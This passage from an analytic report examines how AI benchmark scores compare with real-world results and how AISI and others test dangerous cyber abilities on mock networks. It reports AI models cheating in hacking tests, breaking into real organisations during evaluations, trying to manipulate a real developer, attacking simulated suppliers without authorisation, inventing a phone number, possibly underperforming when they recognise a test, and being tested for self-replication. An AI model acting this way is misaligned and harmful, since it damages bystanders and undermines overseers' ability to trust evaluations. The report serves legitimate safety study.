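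METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI. But it measured improvement by scores on well-defined tests, and warned that these scores may exaggerate the real gain. Anthropic also removed the most important evidence from the published report (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026), so outsiders can't check the estimate.

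### More code and slightly more software

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang counted what developers produced instead of asking them about it. According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 description of their findings, AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but the number of releases, the finished versions that developers publish for others to use, rose by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

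This gap could arise because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose coding takes a third of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times faster while planning, review and testing take as long as before. The whole job then takes 79% of the old time, enough for about 27% more releases. But the explanation may be different, because more activity doesn't always mean faster work. Agents may produce longer code for the same result, or developers may start more projects that they never finish.

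Releases measure finished work better than lines of code do, and a 30% rise is a substantial gain if the new versions are as good as the old ones. Downloads are the only one of these figures that depends on whether other people want the software, but they are slow to respond and miss the programs that companies write for their own use.

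## Test scores and results in medicine, biology, office work and mathematics

A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but few other professions have such a quick check. Comparisons between test scores and real results are therefore rarer outside software, and their findings differ on how well high scores predict those results.

### Medical answers and the people who read them

Guessing raises scores on multiple-choice medical exams. Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 four-option questions. It scores 60% if it leaves the rest blank and about 70% if it guesses. But a doctor who relied on the guessing model would get about 30 wrong answers that looked just like the right ones. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, use medical guessing as an example of how developers can raise a benchmark score while making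 a model less useful.

Patients are less able than doctors to notice a wrong answer. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports that people considered GPT-3's medical answers as valid as doctors' answers, even when the model's accuracy was low. The participants were not patients, and they judged single answers to single questions. GPT-3 is long obsolete, so the study doesn't show how often current models are wrong. But accuracy scores don't measure whether readers can spot a model's errors, and this remains a problem for better models as long as they make any.

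An exam question also supplies the relevant symptoms. Someone asking about their own chest pain has to decide what to mention, and a doctor would usually ask for more information before giving advice.

### Novices in a laboratory

Leading models outperform experts on several written biology tests, and evaluators often treat those scores as a sign that models could help beginners do dangerous work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this inference in a large randomised trial that gave models to people with almost no laboratory experience. The trial used models that did well on three benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions that experts wrote in technical language.

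The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. All 153 participants could search the web, and 77 of them, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the companies' safety filters switched off. The participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main question was how many would complete three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

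Four of the 77 people with models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

So few people finished that this result is weak evidence by itself. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. It would therefore have found no significant difference 64% of the time if models doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if they had no effect, so the likelihood ratio favours no effect over a doubling by only about 1.5 to 1.

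Progress on individual steps is more informative. Participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without models, and they did so about six days sooner. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so a small harmful effect is possible but a threefold improvement is unlikely. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it warrants some caution.

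The trial also suggests why the models helped so little. An expert who writes a test question knows which details matter, whereas a beginner has to work out what to ask and then judge the reply. When participants assembled DNA, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. People with models requested their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

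Of the people given the models, 40% never uploaded a picture, so better use of the models might have helped. But those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate of risk, because newer models have appeared since the trial and novices may become better at getting help from them. However, the trial made the work easier than it would be elsewhere by providing an equipped laboratory and splitting the procedure into separate tasks.

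### One model that scores 85% and 6%

In office work, the largest gap is between two benchmarks that are both presented as representative of it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that professionals in 44 occupations wrote for OpenAI. Other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead uses projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for clients on the platform Upwork.

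GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, has results on both:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, in 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects |
| Typical product | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, graphic design, audio |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Information supplied | Everything needed | Everything needed |
| What counts as success | Graders prefer the model's work or call it a tie | A reasonable client would accept the work, and it is at least as good as the freelancer's |
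| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports the GDPval figure for GPT-5.5. The figure counts ties as successes, so two equally good professionals who tied a fifth of the time would each score 60%, not 50%. GPT-5.5 scored well above 60%.

The Remote Labor Index figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The paper also reports the best result published by July 2026, which was 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%.

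Length does not seem to explain the gap, even though the freelance projects take people four times as long on average. Within the Remote Labor Index, models succeed about as often on long projects as on short ones. Models still can't do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A third benchmark also suggests that length is not the explanation. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports a best score of 30% on APEX-Agents, whose banking, consulting and legal tasks take only two hours on average, at a time when the best GDPval score was 74%. This comparison is rough because the makers of APEX-Agents had revised its tasks to make them harder for models.

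Missing context doesn't explain the difference either, because both benchmarks supply everything the model needs. Grading may explain some of it. Brand and Burnham point out that outsiders don't know how much GDPval's graders judged the work as a paying customer would and how much they judged it by appearance. Still, the graders spent over an hour on each comparison on average, so they didn't just glance at the layout.

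The kind of work probably matters most. In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 45.6% of the early models' failed projects were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, and 17.6% had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files (a project could fail in more than one way). In some, a house's design changed from one view to the next. The models succeeded mainly at audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. The last two are close to what GDPval tests, but they make up a small part of the RLI.

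The GDPval score is therefore more relevant to a company that mostly needs reports, and the Remote Labor Index score to a design studio. Neither score measures the share of a job that a model could take over. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on talking to other people, on unwritten knowledge or on a company's own software, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the prompt omitted some of the context. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need contact with the client. Brand and Burnham conclude that even near-perfect scores would mean that people spend more of their time delegating and checking, not that a model could replace them.

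The gap is also changing quickly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year, although better elicitation explains part of the rise. The first models tested had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The latest had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would.

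At launch, Mazeika and colleagues also had people compare different models' work. Newer models usually won, a sign that the scores would rise, even though nearly all of their work was still unacceptable. A pass rate near zero can hide this kind of progress.

For now, people have to do the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an automated grader and adjusted it until it matched human judgements of earlier models. On the new models, it passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, while people passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice this. The automated grader still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help track progress, but it can't be used to decide whether to rely on a model's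 work.

### Mathematics, where tests and results are closer

Mathematical research has fewer of these problems. A conjecture usually contains all the information needed to understand it, and a proof's validity does not depend on a client's preferences.

FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on Tier 4 in April 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Epoch corrected errors in the problems between those two results, so they don't show exactly how much the models improved. OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September.

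AI systems produced new mathematics well before the test was saturated. OpenAI says an internal version of GPT-5.5, with custom software around it, found a proof about Ramsey numbers, which concern how large a network must be to guarantee that it contains a certain pattern. Lean, a program that checks every logical step, later confirmed the proof. OpenAI says Astra also helped solve long-standing problems before its near-perfect score.

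These results support treating the benchmark as a sign of real mathematical ability. A model that solves only a third of the test problems can still produce a new theorem, because a researcher needs just one success and can discard the failures. OpenAI chose which theorems to announce, so readers can't work out a success rate without knowing how many open problems its models tried. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but mathematicians still have to judge whether the result matters.

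### Agents that could do the engineering but not the research

In most sciences, a researcher also has to decide what evidence would answer a question. Benchmarks of AI research usually avoid this by giving the model a number to improve, such as the training speed of a small language model, and agents have beaten human experts on some of them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the rest of the job with what they call a shadow evaluation:

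1. They found two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public.
2. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, without its methods or findings.
3. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments and full access to the web.
4. The paper's original authors reviewed the result as they would a conference submission.

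The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents first proposed ideas much like the researchers' own, but dismissed these after tests on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach.

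The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance, but they responded mostly by adding caveats. Both finished early with more than half of their model budget unspent, so more money would probably not have helped.

An agent's software can limit its performance, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, and got a similar result. OpenAI had reported that Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on its internal tests of AI research, which include finding bugs and running experiments. Those scores may well be an accurate measure of engineering skill, but they are poor evidence that a model can choose a good experiment.

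Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach after working on the question for months. A fairer comparison would include papers by people who had the same six days. Even so, the scores were low enough that a moderate bias would not have changed the verdict.

Anonymous peer review would remove the bias, but its decisions are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each weak paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

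### Open-world evaluation

Kapoor and colleagues recommend a wider class of tests that they call open-world evaluations. The evaluator gives an agent one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting, and reads the record of what it did instead of calculating an average score. If something unrelated to the ability being tested blocks the agent, such as a website's check for robots, a person may step in, whereas on a benchmark the run would count as a failure.

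Their own first trial had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The programming was easy. The agent also had to write a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get the app through review, which coding benchmarks leave out. It succeeded, but a person had to help once when it forgot where it had stored some login details. The agent also gave Apple an invented phone number, which was visible in the record but would not have been visible in a score of "published" or "not published".

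The trial cost about $1,000. Developing the app took $25 of that, and nearly all the rest was spent on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on a similar project in which agents built a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. These prices make it impractical to repeat such tests hundreds of times.

A single success is compatible with a wide range of abilities. At the usual 5% significance threshold, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, and three successes in three attempts would rule out rates below about 37%. Open-world evaluations are therefore good for showing that something is possible, which is useful to a regulator or an app store that needs time to prepare. They are bad at ranking models, because two runs of one model can differ more than two different models do.

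These tests are also hard to repeat. Websites change, and a later agent may find a published account of an earlier attempt. The record of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so even a careful reader may overlook something important. The more a person helps, the harder it is to tell what the agent did by itself. Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to record every intervention, publish the logs and report the costs. They recommend these tests as an addition to benchmarks, not a replacement.

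### Why some gaps are larger than others

The gaps between scores and results have different causes, and better models will not close them all at the same speed. In the laboratory trial, much of the difficulty was in the interaction between the model and its user. Training users might help, but expertise is not enough, since the experienced programmers in METR's first trial were slower with AI even though they could judge its code. In the freelance projects and the research papers, the agents worked alone, so users did not cause those gaps.

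Long tasks are a less general problem for AI systems than the software results suggest. Success falls with length on METR's tasks, but not on the Remote Labor Index. The research agents stopped before their time ran out, and had trouble judging when their work was good enough. The freelance agents also overrated their own drafts, and adding a critic improved their results. Work often has to meet a stricter standard in real use than on a test, and a system that can't recognise that standard won't use extra time to reach it.

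Missing context affects almost every job but hardly affects a well-stated mathematical problem, which may be one reason progress on FrontierMath coincided with new theorems. Evaluators could measure the effect of missing context on office work by giving a model the same task with and without the background information, as Patwardhan and colleagues did.

The age of the models is the hardest cause to rule out, because field studies are slow. Hong's trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. Only a new trial can show whether current models would help novices more, and those models will probably also be out of date by the time it is published.

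## Mock environments for dangerous abilities

Evaluators cannot test some abilities in the field, because a success would cause the harm they want to prevent. They cannot, for example, have a model attack a real hospital's computers to find out whether it could shut them down. Instead, they build stand-ins, such as a mock company network or, as in the biology trial, laboratory tasks that resemble making a virus.

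### Showing that a system can, and that it can't

Governments and developers want these tests to support either the claim that a system can do something dangerous or the claim that it can't. The first claim needs less evidence, because success under one suitable set of conditions is enough to show an ability. A single mock environment may therefore be enough, provided it is at least as difficult as the real target. The second claim covers every set of conditions that a real attacker could arrange, and evaluators can try only a few of them.

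A handful of failed attempts is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a success rate of up to about 26%, at the usual 5% significance threshold. If its true rate were 20%, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 89% of the time.

Evaluators also have to cover the different routes to the same harm, since a model that misses the one they had in mind may find another. Elicitation has to be strong too, which is why the EU's Code asks developers to match the skill of people who might misuse a model. For example, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a set of self-contained hacking tasks on which models may use only 2.5 million tokens each, so that results stay comparable over time. Six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.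 Under the limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of them. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

Attackers may find better tools or prompts than the testers did, and the next version of a model may be stronger. A claim that a model cannot do a dangerous task therefore needs a safety margin, meaning that the model should also fail at much easier tasks.

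Successes also need checking. AISI looked for cheating in the hacking tests of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. As in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, runs with cheating don't show the intended skill. But a real attacker has no rules to follow, and security officials worry partly about models' talent for finding unintended ways in.

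### The 32-step attack

AISI used to adapt public "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver exploits a weakness in a small system to find a hidden piece of text. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) says that AISI moved to building its own mock networks, known as cyber ranges, because the public challenges were too simple, unrealistic, and poor at representing defensive monitoring.

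The Last Ones range has about 20 machines on four subnetworks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The attacker starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database. AISI's designers planted the weaknesses that make this possible and arranged them in a sequence. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the range's 32 steps into nine milestones, which let evaluators score partial progress.

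AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack, but this figure is best read as a rough guide. For its separate set of shorter tasks, AISI timed experts on just over a third and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, and it warns that those estimates could be too high or too low.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Average steps give earlier warning than completed attacks because they can show that models are improving before any of them finishes.

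By May AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts. That increase alone is weak evidence of improvement, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, gave better evidence. The April version had never completed it, and the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

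Mythos Preview failed in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI warned that the result did not necessarily show a weakness at attacking industrial systems. A claim that the model couldn't complete such an attack would have been wrong within weeks, even though Anthropic released no new model in that time.

Unlike many real companies' networks, The Last Ones has no defenders responding to the attack, no defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. An intruder in a real network might get only one try before someone shut them out. AISI therefore limited its claim to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker can already reach, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

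### A network with no planted route

AISI then moved to a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls, and AISI did not deliberately build in a way through. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

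Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. Twelve successes in 12 runs rule out a success rate below about 78% on this network. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If the people who built the test could be that wrong, safety margins based on expert forecasts need to be generous.

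Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important limits on the result: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had automated protection but no security team, and one of the usual Windows defences was disabled for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start, though the models still had no passwords. The runs therefore show what the models can do once inside a network. AISI plans to test starting positions both inside and outside the network in the next version.

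The error also shows how hard it is to cover every route. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and still left an unintended opening, the kind of mistake ordinary companies also make.

Artificial conditions can also make an attacker's job harder. Zero Energy has no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that pile up in most organisations. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, noted that it may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British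 company networks on their own.

AISI describes the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling" in a blog post quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is right about the models' skill, since a bigger budget or a human helper could only add to it. It is less clear that the findings are a floor for the models' success against a company with a good security team, which would be a harder target than anything in the range.

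Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models' cyber abilities, got a more reassuring result when it tested GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Irregular and AISI may mean different things by "hardened", and the setup error may have helped the models in AISI's test. Still, Irregular's result would have been a poor basis for concluding that Astra couldn't break into a hardened network.

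Irregular also tested skills separately. Astra averaged 100% on the short network-attack exercises but only 52% on evasion, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Evasion matters most when defenders are watching, and Zero Energy had no security team to evade. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to such tests for a similar reason.

AISI has also tested models on a staging copy of its own systems, with the same defences and detection tools as the live version. AISI reports that every model found weaknesses worth fixing. Because these systems were built for real use, the result is some evidence that the skill carries over to real targets, though finding a weakness is only part of an attack.

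### Testing self-replication in pieces

A model that could copy itself to other computers and keep running there would be hard to shut down, so evaluators don't want to test for this ability by letting a model try it. AISI instead tests the component skills separately. Ordinary benchmarks offer little help. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reports an analysis of 194,955 public benchmark questions that found none covering self-replication or evading human oversight.

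A model that can do each component of a task may still fail at the whole task, because errors can accumulate over the stages, as with the Tower of Hanoi. In April, for example, Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level single cyber challenges but finished the 32-step attack in only 30% of attempts.

Failure on one component can be more informative. If every route to replication requires a stage that the model can't manage, the model can't replicate unaided. The evaluator has to be sure that no route avoids that stage and that no person would complete it for the model.

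AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and no model behaved harmfully of its own accord, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Both findings predate the jump in cyber abilities that AISI recorded from April 2026, so they are poor evidence about the newest models.

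### When tests reached real organisations

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and Meta and Google disclosed cases of their own.

AISI had a similar problem in the same month. Over four days it ran seven models through 122 attempts on two ranges, and investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the attempts. In one, Anthropic's Mythos 5, running without its safety filters, tried to manipulate a real software developer, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

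Models broke into real systems at Hugging Face and the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure, none of which were built as tests. This counters the objection that models succeed on mock networks only because someone has arranged the weaknesses for them, and it shows that skill at attacking computers can carry over from artificial settings to real ones. AISI's case is weaker evidence of skill, because it shows that a model will try to manipulate someone but not that it can succeed.

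A list of victims can't show how often the skill carries over, because it leaves out every organisation that models tried and failed to enter. It is also weak evidence about well-defended targets, because an agent that is free to look around will tend to get in where the defences are weakest.

The incidents have also made realistic testing harder. AISI disabled internet access throughout the Zero Energy runs, although a real attacker would have it. On 1 October, AISI published an account of security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained. Stricter isolation protects bystanders, but it can remove tools that a model would have in real use, which makes a failure less informative.

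### Models that recognise a test

A model may detect that it is in a mock environment, perhaps because the company has an odd name or the network has no users. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It matters because a model that detects a test may behave differently than it would in real use.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. The rise is large, but it comes from a single run, and the percentages depend on how researchers decide that a model has noticed it is being tested. Counting remarks in a model's written reasoning, for example, would miss cases where it noticed but didn't say so. For similar reasons, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that claims about evaluation awareness need explicit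 conditions, denominators and scoring procedures.

Later evidence supports this but doesn't include a comparable rate. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. They warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

If a model recognised a test and deliberately underperformed, its failure would be weaker evidence that it can't carry out the attack. Success is more reliable evidence, because a model cannot complete an attack that is beyond its ability.

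Awareness is a bigger problem for tests of what a model will choose to do. In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. TNW reports rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that realised the suppliers weren't real might attack them more freely than it would real ones, or it might hold back because it expected to be checked. We can't tell from the rates alone whether either happened.

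### Turning results into decisions

Developers have to decide how to release a model before anyone knows for certain what it can do. Many set thresholds in advance and apply stricter safeguards to models that cross them. In practice, the decision often depends on whether tests can rule out a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

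OpenAI reached its decision on GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached Critical, a level above High in its rating of cyber abilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it named Astra its first model rated Critical. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full abilities.

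Acting on "can't rule it out" makes sense when one possible mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without restrictions does 20 times as much harm as restricting a model. Restrictions are then justified whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5%. A failed test lowers that chance from 50% to 5% only if a model without the dangerous ability is 19 times as likely to fail as a model with it. Even on a test that no incapable model could pass, this requires capable models to fail no more than about 5% of the time.

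A developer that waited for proof could have taken Irregular's finding on fully hardened targets as a reason not to restrict Astra. OpenAI was more cautious, and the Zero Energy result later supported its choice. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a report from the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, says the models' behaviour on the range supports OpenAI's assessment that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold.

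A decision that a model is below a threshold also goes out of date. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut its estimate to 4.7 months. If a threshold is set at tasks four times as long as today's best model can complete, developers would reach it in 16 months at the slower rate and in just over nine months at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

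One developer's restrictions don't apply to other developers' models. Haigh expects open-weight models with abilities comparable to Astra's to become available during 2027. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's safeguards. He advises organisations to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.
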